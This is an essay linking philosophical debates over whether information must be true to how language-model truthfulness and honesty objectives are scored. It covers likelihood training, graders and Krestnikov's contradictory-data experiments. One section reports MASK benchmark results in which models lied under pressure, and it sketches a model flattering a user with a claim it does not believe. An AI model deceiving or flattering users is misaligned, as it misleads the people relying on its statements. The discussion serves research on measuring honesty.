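# What truthfulness objectives should measure if information must be true

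## False information and language-model objectives: the terms needed

The false sentence "Humans use only 10 percent of their brains" appears often on the web. Live Science's *Do we really use only 10% of our brains?* traces the claim to 1936, when the American writer Lowell Thomas, introducing a self-help book by Dale Carnegie, credited the psychologist William James with saying that the average man develops only 10% of his latent mental ability. Later retellings replaced "mental ability" with "brain". The McGovern Institute's *Do we only use 10 percent of our brain?* (2024) explains that people use the whole brain every day and that it stays intensely active even during sleep.

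A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, adjusting it to assign that writing a higher probability. Where the writing includes the false sentence about the brain, training favours a model that predicts the sentence well. According to two twentieth-century philosophers, Fred Dretske and Paul Grice, such a sentence gives its reader no information about the brain. If they are right, training partly rewards a model for producing sentences that inform nobody of what they state. What would a score have to measure to reward a model for informing people?

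### Propositions, meaning and data

A proposition is what a declarative sentence states. An English sentence and its French translation state the same proposition. A proposition's truth value is true or false, depending on how the world is. A false proposition is still a proposition. "The earth has two moons", an example from Floridi's *From Data to Semantic Information* (2003), states something as definite as a true sentence about the moon does.

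Dretske's *Epistemology and Information* uses Grice's distinction between natural and non-natural meaning to explain how sentences can be false. The sentence "She has the measles" has non-natural meaning, so it means that she has the measles even when she is well. Red spots on her face have natural meaning, so they cannot mean measles if she does not have the measles. They may mean only that she has eaten too many sweets. Dretske identifies information with natural meaning. The rings in a tree stump can carry the information that the tree is twenty years old only if it is twenty years old.

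A sentence may therefore carry information different from what it means. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the example of Herman, who says that he will not come to a party. His statement means only that he will not come, but by making it he may also reveal that he dislikes the host or that he speaks English. Similarly, a web page that repeats the 10 percent claim may carry information about what its writer believed or copied, but on Dretske's account it carries none about brains.

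Floridi starts with a more basic term, data. He defines a datum as a difference, so a black dot on a white page is a datum only together with the white around it. Data are well-formed when they follow the rules of the system they belong to, as the words of an English sentence follow English grammar. They are meaningful when they have a meaning in that system, whether or not anyone can read it. Egyptian hieroglyphs, for example, had meaning before the Rosetta Stone helped scholars decipher them.

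### Shannon's information and semantic information

Engineers use the word "information" for something else. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, asked how to reproduce at one point a message selected at another. Shannon granted that messages often have meaning, but wrote, "These semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." The engineer cares that the message is one of a set of possible messages, because the equipment has to handle any of them. If a teletype machine has 32 equally likely symbols, each symbol conveys five bits, where a bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. The figure is the same whether the symbols spell out a correct train time, a wrong one or nonsense.

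The same paper contains a distant forerunner of the language model. Shannon produced imitation English by choosing each word at random, with probabilities that depended on the previous word, which gave text such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Present-day models take account of far more of the preceding text and write far better. But Shannon's procedure did not take into account whether anything was true, and training a model only to predict text does not directly do so either.

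Semantic information is what a message says about the world, as opposed to how improbable its symbols are. The first detailed theory of it came from the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap in 1952. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), their theory accounted for a sentence's content but did not require the sentence to be true, so a false sentence that said a great deal counted as highly informative.

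### Two rival definitions

By the time Floridi wrote, information scientists and database designers had largely settled on a similarly tolerant definition. This standard definition says that semantic information consists of one or more data that are well-formed and meaningful. It follows that meaningful content is information whether it is true or false, a position Floridi called *alethic neutrality*, from the Greek word for truth.

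Floridi's own definition keeps these conditions and adds that the data must be truthful. He uses "truthful" rather than "true" because data need not be linguistic. A map can represent a coastline truthfully, though it would be odd to call the map true. The claim that content is semantic information only if it is true is called the *veridicality thesis*. Floridi also excludes tautologies, such as "it will rain or it will not", which are true whatever happens, so on his view truth is necessary for information but not sufficient.

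The thesis that information must be true is older than its name. Dretske writes that information, unlike meaning, "has to be true", and that misinformation is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Grice wrote in 1989 that false information "just is not information". Dretske knew that computer scientists call both true and false sentences information, since a computer stores "Paris is the capital of Italy" the same way it stores the correct sentence about France. He allowed that this usage may do no harm for some purposes, but a theory of knowledge cannot adopt it, because nobody can know what is false.

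The sentence "Humans use only 10 percent of their brains" is false, but it consists of data, is good English and has a clear meaning. It is therefore semantic information about the brain under the standard definition, but only meaningful content under Floridi's. The sentence "Many people believe that humans use only 10 percent of their brains" is information under both definitions, since it is true.

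Philosophers disagree about which definition to adopt. Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman followed Dretske in their theory of information flow, while Fox had already argued in 1983 that information can be true or false and that only misinformation has to be false. Lundgren, a recent defender of neutrality, treats true content as a subclass called "veridical semantic information". Both camps recognise a category of content that is meaningful and true, but they disagree over whether it is all of semantic information or one part of it. Their arguments concern ordinary usage, contradictions and paradoxes of self-reference.

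### Metrics, objectives and rewards

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a metric as "A statistic that you care about." An objective is a metric that the training algorithm is designed to optimise. The share of a model's answers that agree with an answer key is a metric if a developer computes and publishes it. It becomes an objective once the developer trains the model to increase that share. A flaw in a metric misleads the people who read it, and if the metric is used as an objective, the flaw also shapes the model.

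A reward is a number that a model receives for something it has produced. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries things out and a training procedure makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. For language models, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) lists several things the number may encode, including a task-specific metric, a human preference score and a result that a program can check. In a looser sense, any objective "rewards" whatever improves it, so training on web text rewards a model for predicting the myths in it.

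*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the three stages in which developers typically train a model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. The last stage improves the model through feedback on its responses, often by reinforcement learning. For questions about truth, the important difference is that the first two stages raise the probability of text that somebody else wrote, whereas reinforcement learning scores text that the model wrote itself.

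*Likelihood training* raises the probability a model assigns to given text. The model reads a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The procedure then compares these probabilities with the actual next token, using a measure called cross-entropy, and adjusts the model to make that token more probable. The model therefore does better by predicting the brain myth on a page that repeats it and the debunking on a page that debunks it. Facts about brains affect the calculation only through their influence on what people wrote. *AI Deception* (2023) distinguishes the goal of predicting how a text will continue from the goal of modelling the world accurately.

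*TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built around popular misconceptions, introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that have a high likelihood in the training text. Larger models at first repeated misconceptions more often on that test, but still larger ones have reversed the trend. Models now commonly answer well when asked how much of the brain people use. In one example from *SAE-SSV* (2025), an unmodified model answered that the 10 percent figure was a common myth. After the researchers altered the model's internal representations, it answered that people never use 90 percent of the brain. The model could evidently produce either answer, and likelihood training alone does not determine which one a user will see.

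A model's errors can also differ from the errors in its data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows theoretically that a model can produce false outputs even when its training text contains no errors. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), small models failed to filter out falsehoods that were consistent or learnable, but this does not mean they absorbed every falsehood.

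In training on graded answers, the model writes a whole answer, a grader scores it, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes two common graders. One is a reward model, a second network that has learned from human comparisons which answers people prefer. The other is an automatic verifier, which scores each answer against a criterion of correctness. With a verifier, a developer can make the score depend on whether an answer is true, or at least on whether it passes a check for truth. A reward model offers weaker assurance of truth, because people may prefer a false answer that they find convincing.

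### Truthfulness and honesty

A score for a model's statements could measure their truthfulness or their honesty. Truthfulness is how far the statements are true, and honesty is how far they match what the model believes.

Suppose that a model believes, in whatever sense a model believes things, the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. If it tells a user so, the reply is honest, because the model believes it, but untruthful, because it is false. Now suppose that another user plainly wants to hear that people use the whole brain, and the model says so to please them. That reply is truthful, since it happens to be correct, but dishonest, since the model believes otherwise.

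Benchmarks have often conflated factual correctness with honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain that developers present tests of correctness as tests of honesty, so a model that has merely become more accurate appears to have become more honest. To measure a model's belief separately, they ask about a fact several times in a neutral way and treat a consistent answer as the belief. They also give the model a reason to state something else, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. They count a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie, and they record evasive answers and cases with no stable belief separately.

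Accuracy in this scheme compares the model's belief with the facts, whereas truthfulness, as defined above, concerns the statement. The model that flatters its user with a correct claim about the brain would be classed as inaccurate, because its belief is false, and as lying, because its statement contradicts its belief. It would get no credit under the scheme for saying something true.

Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (a correlation of −0.60). These results show that a developer cannot infer a model's honesty from a test of its factual knowledge. None of the leading models whose honesty rates Ren and colleagues report was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. The models date from early 2025 and were tested under deliberate pressure, so the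 figures are little guide to how often a current model lies in ordinary use.

### The parts of a truthfulness objective

If information must be true, an objective meant to reward information must give no credit for false content, however detailed or plausible. If alethic neutrality is correct, false content can also be information, so a developer who wants truth has to require it separately.

The first choice is what quantity to score, such as the probability of a text or the amount of true content in it. The second is the unit to score, since a long answer can mix true and false claims, and a single verdict on the whole answer would hide the mixture. The objective must also specify how to score hedged answers, lucky guesses and admissions of not knowing. No grader can compare an answer with the truth itself, so the objective needs a substitute for it, such as a stored answer, a document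 or a proof checker. An objective for honesty also needs some link to what the model believes. The last choice is how to use the score in training, whether to select the text a model learns from or to reward its answers.

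## Arguments over whether information must be true

In *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?*, Floridi (2005) applies the veridicality thesis only to declarative content, which describes how things are and from which somebody might learn about the world. A language model's answer to a factual question is content of this kind. He sets aside orders, invitations, chess moves and music files, which people also call information but which are neither true nor false. Floridi defends the thesis with a test of how the adjective "false" works, a paradox in the theory of Bar-Hillel and Carnap, and an argument about how a store of information can lose some of its contents. An older argument, which Dretske made central, appeals to knowledge.

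### The splitting test

Floridi builds a test on the difference between "male constable" and "false constable", adapting a distinction between two uses of adjectives that the philosopher Peter Geach had revived in 1956. A male constable is male and is a constable, so the description splits into two true claims, with "male" adding a property to the constable. "False constable" does not split in this way because "false" cancels the noun, since someone who only pretends to be a constable is not one.

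He then applies the test to the sentence "The earth has two moons". "False proposition" passes because what the sentence expresses is both a proposition and false. "Digital information" also passes. But in his view "false information" fails, because it would be a mistake to say that what the sentence expresses is both information about the number of the earth's moons and false. He concludes that false information is not information, just as a false constable is not a constable.

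The argument depends on that verdict about the moons. Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information without Truth*, object that the verdict is just an instance of the thesis Floridi set out to prove. They hold that "The earth has two moons" is both information and false, so for them "false information" does split. English has precedents for either reading, since a false duck is not a duck, but a false impression is an impression and false testimony is testimony. Floridi (2007), in *In Defence of the Veridical Nature of Semantic Information*, accepts that false teeth are still teeth, but asserts that "false information" belongs with "false policeman" instead. The test cannot show where the phrase belongs, because one has to decide that before applying it. Demir (2014), in *Taking stock*, also finds the argument circular.

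Lundgren also questions the examples. Floridi lists "false alarm" among the phrases in which the adjective means that the noun does not apply, but an alarm that goes off when there is no fire has still gone off. Testimony is a harder case for Floridi. If two witnesses contradict each other, his thesis implies that the jury must work out which testimony is information. Lundgren finds it more natural to say that the jury has information from both witnesses and must work out which of it is true.

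However, ordinary usage supports both sides, so the defenders of neutrality cannot use it to settle the matter. Lundgren repeats two remarks that, according to the philosopher Pieter Adriaans, most people accept. One is that if I get the information that something is so, I know it is so. The other is that secret services sometimes distribute false information. The first implies that information is true, and the second implies that it need not be.

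Floridi also considers the suggestion that false content must be information because people can use it. Suppose two guests are coming to dinner, one of them a vegetarian, and somebody tells the host to expect exactly three, one of them a vegetarian. The host will cook enough food. Floridi replies that only the part about the vegetarian is information, and that the host was lucky, since the true number might have been a hundred. But he concedes that if the host knows roughly how far off such estimates usually are, the false figure may be more useful than the true statement that fewer than a thousand guests are coming. The thesis therefore gives a developer no reason to think that every true answer is more useful than every false one.

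### The Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox

Bar-Hillel and Carnap measured the content of a sentence by how much it rules out. "The meeting is next Wednesday at seven" says more than "The meeting is next week" because it excludes more possibilities, and for the same reason it is less likely to be true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, they defined the content of a sentence s as

cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

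where p(s) is the probability of s before any evidence comes in, with every possible state of the world equally likely. Take one throw of a fair die. "It landed on an even number" has a probability of 1/2 and so a content of 1/2, while "It landed on six" has a probability of 1/6 and a content of 5/6. "It landed on six or it did not" is certain, so its content is 0. "It landed on six and it did not" cannot be true. Its probability is 0 and its content is 1, the highest score available. They also defined a second, logarithmic measure, log₂(1/p(s)), on which the sentence about even numbers carries one bit and the contradiction carries an infinite amount.

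Floridi named this result the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. Bar-Hillel and Carnap had already noticed it and saw nothing wrong with it, since they did not require information to be true. They wrote, "A self-contradictory sentence asserts too much; it is too informative to be true." Their position is consistent because their formula measures how much a sentence asserts, and a contradiction asserts more than any possible world could satisfy.

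Using such a formula to score a language model would reward detail whether or not the detail is true, and contradictions would be a minor problem by comparison. For example, "Humans use only 10 percent of their brains, all of it in the left half" is less probable than the myth alone, so it has more content and would score higher.

Floridi removes the paradox by requiring information to be true. On the usual view no contradiction is true, so no contradiction is information. He also measures a statement's distance from the situation it describes instead of its probability. This remedy goes further than the paradox requires, since a theory could exclude contradictions and still admit ordinary falsehoods. It may also fail to exclude contradictions, because, as Allo (2010) points out in *A classical prejudice?*, the requirement is compatible with dialetheism, the view that some contradictions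 are true. A dialetheist could accept that information must be true and still count some contradictions as information, unless Floridi added a rule that information cannot also be false.

Lundgren accepts that contradictions are information but rejects the assumption that all information is informative. The result looks absurd only to someone who makes that assumption. For Lundgren, content can be information because it is meaningful, but whether it informs anyone may depend on whether it is true. A contradiction is then information that is not informative. The formula would still have to be revised to measure informativeness, and Lundgren suggests that Floridi's own measure might work.

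Fresco and Michael (2016), in *Information and Veridicality*, also deny that information and informativeness are the same thing. They trace the appearance of paradox to two further mistakes about logic. One is to treat logic as a theory of what people should infer, and the other is to assume that it is rational to draw any conclusion that validly follows. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so either mistake can make a contradiction look like a source of unlimited conclusions. Someone who notices that two of their beliefs conflict does better to give one up than to draw arbitrary conclusions from them.

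### The argument from lost information

Even if the paradox justifies excluding contradictions, it leaves ordinary falsehoods such as the brain myth untouched. Floridi's 2007 argument is meant to exclude those too. It starts from four principles, in which H stands for the amount of informative content and P for probability:

- No information has negative content: H(x) ≥ 0.
- The contents of two different pieces of information add up: H(x ∪ y) = H(x) + H(y).
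- A proposition that is certain has no content: if P(φ) = 1, then H(φ) = 0.
- A proposition with no content is not information.

Floridi begins by counting every proposition as information, then removes the problem cases. He removes tautologies because they are certain and so have no content, and contradictions because of the paradox. This leaves contingent propositions, which could have been either true or false. If their contents are never negative and always add up, a database becomes more informative with every sentence added, even if every second sentence denies the one before it. Floridi finds this absurd. A person who receives a statement and its denial, and can't tell which source to trust, has learned nothing about the matter. He therefore also excludes inconsistent collections of propositions.

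In the last step of his argument, Floridi imagines that the only surviving manuscript of an ancient work states, correctly, "Sextus Empiricus died in 201 AD, when Simplicius went to Rome". A fire could destroy this information, and so could a copyist who scrambled the letters. Floridi argues that a copyist could also destroy it by writing that Sextus was alive in 201 AD, when Simplicius went to Alexandria. If falsehoods are information, however, the copyist has only replaced one piece of information with another, and the total has not fallen. Floridi concludes that only contingent truths are information.

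Scarantino and Piccinini accept that the total amount of information stays the same but deny that this matters. If someone replaces every truth in a chemistry manuscript with a truth from biology that has just as much content, every sentence is still true and the total is unchanged, yet the manuscript has lost all its information about chemistry. People usually care whether a text still carries the particular information it used to carry, and whether anything that replaced it is worth as much to someone who wants to know. A copyist who turns truths into falsehoods removes the original information and puts something less valuable in its place, whichever definition of information is correct. The reply is convincing because the biology example shows that a text can lose something important without containing any false sentences.

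Other critics have challenged the argument's steps. *Reconsidering the Second Argument on the Veridicality Thesis* (Enomoto, 2023) quotes an example from Demir, in which someone changes a record of a coin toss from heads to tails. The two statements have equal content, so Demir sees no reason to expect the amount of information to fall. Demir also objects that the contents of statements add up only when the statements are independent. "The meeting is next week" and "The meeting is next Wednesday" overlap, so adding their contents counts the overlap twice. A statement and its denial are not independent either. The absurd result that a database grows with every denial therefore comes from the faulty adding rule, and gives no reason to stop counting falsehoods as information.

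Enomoto's own criticism is that the final step needs an assumption Floridi never states. If a store holds 10 units of content, adding a true sentence worth 2 would bring it to 12. If a copyist falsifies the sentence first and the false version is worth 1, the store ends up with 11 units, which is less than 12 but still more than the original 10. Adding a falsehood shrinks the store only if the falsehood has negative content, and quantities of information are normally never negative. Enomoto finds that without assuming negative content, the argument excludes only tautologies, contradictions and inconsistent collections. That leaves a consistent set of statements that may be true or false, which is already enough to avoid the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox.

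The difference between no content and negative content affects how a truthfulness objective should score false answers. If a false answer merely contains no information, it should score the same as silence. A developer who wants false answers to score worse needs a further reason, such as the damage a falsehood does to the other beliefs of someone who accepts it.

### Information and knowledge

Dretske required information to be true because he thought it yields knowledge. Floridi illustrates the connection with a student who can state a theorem but cannot explain why it holds. The student is informed of the theorem without knowing it. If the theorem is wrong, the student is misinformed, and it would be odd to say that the student has information about it. According to *A Floridian dilemma* (Søe, 2019), Floridi wants information to replace justification in the analysis of knowledge, so that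 a belief counts as knowledge because it rests on information, which would therefore have to be true.

Scarantino and Piccinini agree that information can yield knowledge but deny that it always does. When a doorbell rings, there is usually a visitor at the door, though sometimes children have rung it and run away. People answer the door because a visitor is more likely when the bell rings than when it doesn't (P(visitor | ring) > P(visitor | no ring)). This is true even when nobody is there, so the ring still carries information about a visitor.

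Scarantino and Piccinini concede that a doorbell's ring carries the information *that* a visitor is at the door only if a visitor is there. Dretske had already allowed that information *about* something comes in degrees. For doorbells, smoke and measles spots, the two sides therefore differ over little more than whether to say "information that" or "information about". But Scarantino and Piccinini do not make the same concession for sentences, which have their meaning by convention. They hold that a sentence can carry the information that the bus is full when the bus is nearly empty.

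A language model's answer resembles both the doorbell and the sentence. If the model is usually right, its answer raises the probability that what it states is true, and a user may act reasonably on an answer that turns out to be false. But the user asked whether something is true, and a false answer gets that wrong even if the model is generally reliable.

Fresco, McGivern and Ghose (2017), in *Information, veridicality, and inferential knowledge*, challenge the link with knowledge directly, arguing that people can gain knowledge by inference from false information. Suppose a host counts 52 guests when there are 53, and concludes that 60 chairs will be enough. The count is false, but the host surely knows there are enough chairs. A possible answer, found in Floridi's earlier paper, is that when somebody infers a truth from a falsehood, only the truth is information. That protects the thesis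 but weakens the larger project somewhat, because the host's knowledge came from the count, and if the count was not information, then something other than information can support knowledge.

### "This is not semantic information"

Lundgren argues against the veridicality thesis with a paradox that does not rely on intuitions about usage. Suppose the sentence "This is not semantic information" satisfies every condition for being information except, possibly, truth. If the sentence is true, it satisfies that condition too, so it is information, which makes it false. If it is false, it is not information, but that is what it states, so it is true. The thesis therefore implies that the sentence is information if and only if it is not.

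The neutral definition avoids this difficulty. Because the sentence is meaningful, it counts as information and is therefore false. Ferguson's *Two paradoxes of semantic information* constructs a similar pair of statements. Theories such as Dretske's and Floridi's imply that these statements both convey information and do not convey it.

A defender of the thesis might call Lundgren's sentence meaningless. Lundgren replies that any English speaker understands it, and that only someone who already accepts the thesis would think it meaningless. The defender also faces a follow-up sentence: "Either this sentence is meaningful but not information, or it is not meaningful." Calling this one meaningless makes its second half true, so the defender must accept a true sentence that has no meaning. The defender could instead follow the logician Alfred Tarski and forbid a language to describe its own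 sentences as true, or in this case as information. But then nobody could state the veridicality thesis in the language it applies to, and "information" is an everyday word.

Lundgren presents the paradox as a drawback of the thesis, not a refutation, which seems fair. Knowledge also requires truth, and the sentence "Nobody knows that this sentence is true" raises a comparable puzzle, but few philosophers have concluded from it that people can know falsehoods.

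### Forecasts and other unchecked statements

A weather forecast predicts some sun and three to five millimetres of rain tomorrow. Most people would call the forecast information today. Lundgren objects that under the veridicality thesis, which holds that information must be true, they would have to see how the weather turned out before they could classify it. The thesis also implies that Newton's mechanics is not information, because Einstein showed that it is not strictly true. A defender might say that Newton's theory is truthful enough for most purposes, but then it would be information for someone building a bridge and not for someone correcting the clocks on a navigation satellite. Lundgren finds it more sensible to call the theory information that is not strictly true.

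James Fetzer, who criticised Floridi's definition in 2004, used a related example, "There is life elsewhere in the universe", whose truth nobody may ever discover. Scarantino and Piccinini share Fetzer's conclusion that information can be false, but they reject this argument for it. Under the veridicality thesis, the sentence is information if there is life elsewhere, whether or not anyone knows it. They are also unpersuaded by Fetzer's point that blood spots, brain scans and tree rings lack the structure of a sentence, since a sentence can always describe the fact that a tree has thirty-three rings.

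Their answer to Fetzer also weakens the objection from forecasts. A forecast could be information today even though nobody can tell until tomorrow, at least if statements about the future are already true or false, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle. People would often be unable to apply Floridi's term, but a definition can be correct even when it is hard to apply. A grader does have to apply it, though, and cannot use a forecast's truth under either definition before the outcome is known. The grader can only judge the forecast against the evidence available so far or postpone the score.

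### Information in cognitive science and computing

Scarantino and Piccinini reject the thesis that information must be true mainly because of how scientists use the word "information". Psychologists describe thinking as information processing even when the content is false. One study they cite, by Chen in 2002, found that older adults were more likely than young adults to believe false information. If the thesis were right, psychologists would have to say that the mind processes two different things, information and misinformation, and computer scientists would have to say the same of computers. Scarantino and Piccinini consider this correction uncharitable and unnecessary. Fresco and Michael likewise conclude that the thesis is false if "information" is to help explain human cognition.

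False content has effects that such explanations must cover. Lundgren cites 2016 research by Thorson, which found that negative political information continued to shape people's attitudes after it had been effectively discredited.

Scarantino and Piccinini also argue from instructions. A computer stores instructions and data as the same kind of strings, and instructions are neither true nor false. They ask why false data should not carry information if instructions do. This argument is weaker because, as Scarantino and Piccinini acknowledge, Floridi had excluded instructions from the start.

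Defenders of the thesis can reply that "information" has many uses and that no theory should be expected to cover them all. Scarantino and Piccinini agree that it has many uses, and they do not object to a theory of knowledge that requires information to be true. But they reject Floridi's stronger claim that every theory of semantic information must require this, and on this point they have the better case. Anyone explaining why a language model repeats the myth about the brain has to mention the false sentences it learned from, and the explanation is the same whether or not those sentences count as information. However, explaining why a model gave an answer does not determine whether a developer should reward it.

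### A neutral concept with a true part

Søe argues that the whole dispute is verbal, using the philosopher David Chalmers's test of banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Here, "information" is replaced by two terms, "information₁" for truthful content and "information₂" for meaningful content of any kind. Floridi and his critics accept both concepts, so they disagree only about which one to call "information".

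Lundgren's proposal gives each side most of what it wants. Semantic information need not be true, so the forecast, the false testimony and Newton's mechanics all qualify. Lundgren keeps veridical semantic information as a subconcept because informativeness depends on truth. Today's forecast is information whatever happens tomorrow, but tomorrow's weather may determine whether it was informative. The sentence about Sextus Empiricus was still information after the copyist falsified it, but it was no longer informative. People also call a true statement uninformative when they already knew it or needed to know something else.

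Under this proposal, the choice of term leaves most of the practical question open. Whether developers reward "information" or "veridical semantic information", they would give no credit for the myth about the brain and some for the correction. They must still decide how much credit a vague truth deserves.

The choice of definition matters more when a developer borrows someone else's measure of information. Bar-Hillel and Carnap's formula measures content regardless of whether it is true, so a developer who used it believing that information is always true would reward elaborate falsehoods.

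Neither definition rules out answers that are true but misleading. In Søe's example, the police fail to recognise a bank robber and ask him where the robber is. He replies, "He is not far away." The reply is true, so it is information on Floridi's definition and veridical semantic information on Lundgren's, yet it leads the police to believe that they are talking to someone else. Søe takes such cases as a reason to define information without reference to truth, so that both true and false ways of misleading people can count as information. However, changing the definition would not lower the reply's score on a truthfulness objective. The objective would also have to take into account what an answer leads its reader to believe.

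## What likelihood training rewards

Likelihood training scores a model on how well it predicts existing text, whether or not that text is true. Under certain conditions it still makes true answers more likely, and a developer who wants to reward truth needs to know what those conditions are.

### Cross-entropy and the capital of Australia

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives cross-entropy as the standard pre-training objective. Measured in bits, it is

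L(q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

where p(x) is how often the text x comes next in the training data and q(x) is the probability the model gave it. The penalty for a single prediction, −log₂ q(x), is close to zero if the model gave a high probability to what came next. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training lowers the average penalty.

Suppose that 70% of the texts in a corpus that complete "The capital of Australia is" have "Sydney", and only 30% have the correct answer, "Canberra". A model that gives Canberra the probability q, and Sydney the rest, has a loss of

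L = −0.3 log₂ q − 0.7 log₂(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where 0.3/q = 0.7/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.3. The probabilities of the model with the lowest loss therefore match the shares in the corpus.

| Model | Sydney | Canberra | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the corpus | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Nearly sure of the false answer | 99% | 1% | 2.00 |
| Nearly sure of the true answer | 1% | 99% | 4.66 |

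The model that is 99% sure of Canberra has a loss of about 0.01 bits whenever the text has Canberra and 6.64 bits whenever it has Sydney, which appears more often. A model completely certain of Canberra would have an infinite loss. The formula doesn't favor falsehood, since the model that is 99% sure of Sydney also does worse than the one that matches the corpus frequencies. But if Australia moved its government to Sydney tomorrow, every figure in the table would stay the same, because the loss depends on the distribution of text and not on which city is the capital.

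The penalty log₂(1/q) has the same form as Bar-Hillel and Carnap's logarithmic measure of content, but training penalizes the model for the improbability that they counted as content. Neither measure depends on truth, so accepting the veridicality thesis would not change the loss. It would only mean that a developer could not describe a low loss as a sign that the model had learned semantic information.

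A user may see a larger share of false answers than the corpus contains, depending on how the developer has the model choose words. If the model picks each word at random according to its probabilities, it outputs Sydney seven times out of ten. If it always picks the most probable word, it outputs Sydney every time.

Real models predict from much more context than one short phrase, which can make their answers more accurate. If the texts that say Canberra all come from reference works and the texts that say Sydney all come from casual posts, a model that can distinguish the two styles lowers its loss from 0.88 bits to nearly zero. It will then answer correctly when a prompt resembles a reference work and incorrectly when it resembles a casual post.

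### Training on contradictory answers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov tested what happens when true and false answers are equally common and appear in the same style. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The problems covered arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. The main models had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and further experiments used models with up to 3.08 billion.

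In one corpus, a program created the wrong solutions by inserting a random error into each problem. In another, it applied the same false rule to every problem of a type. Krestnikov proposed that a model can work out the false rule's answer from the problem, just as it can work out the right one, but can only memorise a random error.

To measure the result, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the program could have produced for a problem and calculated

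share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(false) over all the wrong solutions)

A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%, because half of the training solutions to each problem were correct. A score above 50% would mean that something besides frequency favored the correct answer.

| Wrong solutions in the corpus | 86 million parameters | 418 million to 3.08 billion |
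|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 59.0% | 54.5–56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 48.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| Error chosen by a learnable pattern | not run | 43.1–44.7% |

When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer, and the figure was 59.4% on a second corpus made with a different generator. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct answer had no advantage. The smaller models assigned it between 43.5% and 46.4%, mostly because the false solutions happened to be slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct answer's share was between 46.7% and 49.3% at all four model sizes.

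The learnable pattern in the table's last row combined features of the other two corpora. The wrong solutions came from the same large set of possible errors as the random ones, but a digit visible in the problem determined which error appeared. The correct answer's share fell to about 43%, although it still held 65.1% at 474 million parameters when compared only with the particular false answer the models had seen. The models also gave probability to other wrong solutions, and Krestnikov could not determine whether they had shifted towards the false system or had just become less confident in the correct one.

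Earlier work usually compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, which exaggerates any preference for truth. If a problem has ten possible errors, a model that copies frequencies might give 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each error. The correct answer then wins every comparison by ten to one, even though the model has no preference for it. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution won 87.4% of such pairwise comparisons. Its share of the probability was 77.6% against the one error that was in the corpus, but 59.0% against all possible errors. Measured as the excess over 50%, the pairwise results overstated the preference three- to fourfold.

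This discovery led Krestnikov to withdraw three claims from the first version of the paper. The first was that models disfavour a false system more strongly the longer its shortest description is. In one supporting experiment, increasing the number of false rules from one to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, but the share against all errors barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The other experiment used a single false rule that needed a table of up to 64 constants, and the apparent effect again disappeared once the measure included every possible error. The second claim was that consistent errors leave the correct answer below chance, a result that was due to the shorter solutions. The third was that the preference for truth appears in models of every size. On the main corpus it appeared only at 86 million parameters, though the measure could miss a slight preference in very small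 models because they give much of their probability to solutions that never occurred.

The simplest rule in the experiment with the table of constants is an exception to the general pattern. It was perfectly consistent, yet the correct answer scored 55.6% against it at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. The rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, which may be relevant, but Krestnikov has no measured explanation. It is therefore too strong to conclude that a consistent falsehood always does as well as the truth.

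Frequency had a large effect when the falsehood was consistent. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. These pairwise figures are reliable because each problem had only one wrong solution. Random errors were less damaging. When each correct solution appeared alongside four different random errors, the model gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from copying the training frequencies.

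Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by consistently replacing names, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mixture of original and altered paragraphs favoured the original in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs.

These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and most of the evidence comes from one kind of formal mathematics. Still, the distinction between random and consistent errors is useful for thinking about web text. Misprinted dates and arithmetic slips vary from page to page, so a model may partly average them out. But pages that repeat the false claim that people use only 10 percent of their brains all make the same error, and likelihood training offers little protection against such errors.

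### How a representation of truth can arise

Even a model that often predicts false text may represent which statements are true. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. Researchers have repeatedly found that a weighted sum of these numbers can separate true statements from false ones, and that the same weights can work for statements about both arithmetic and capital cities. This signal needs an explanation because training never labels anything as true.

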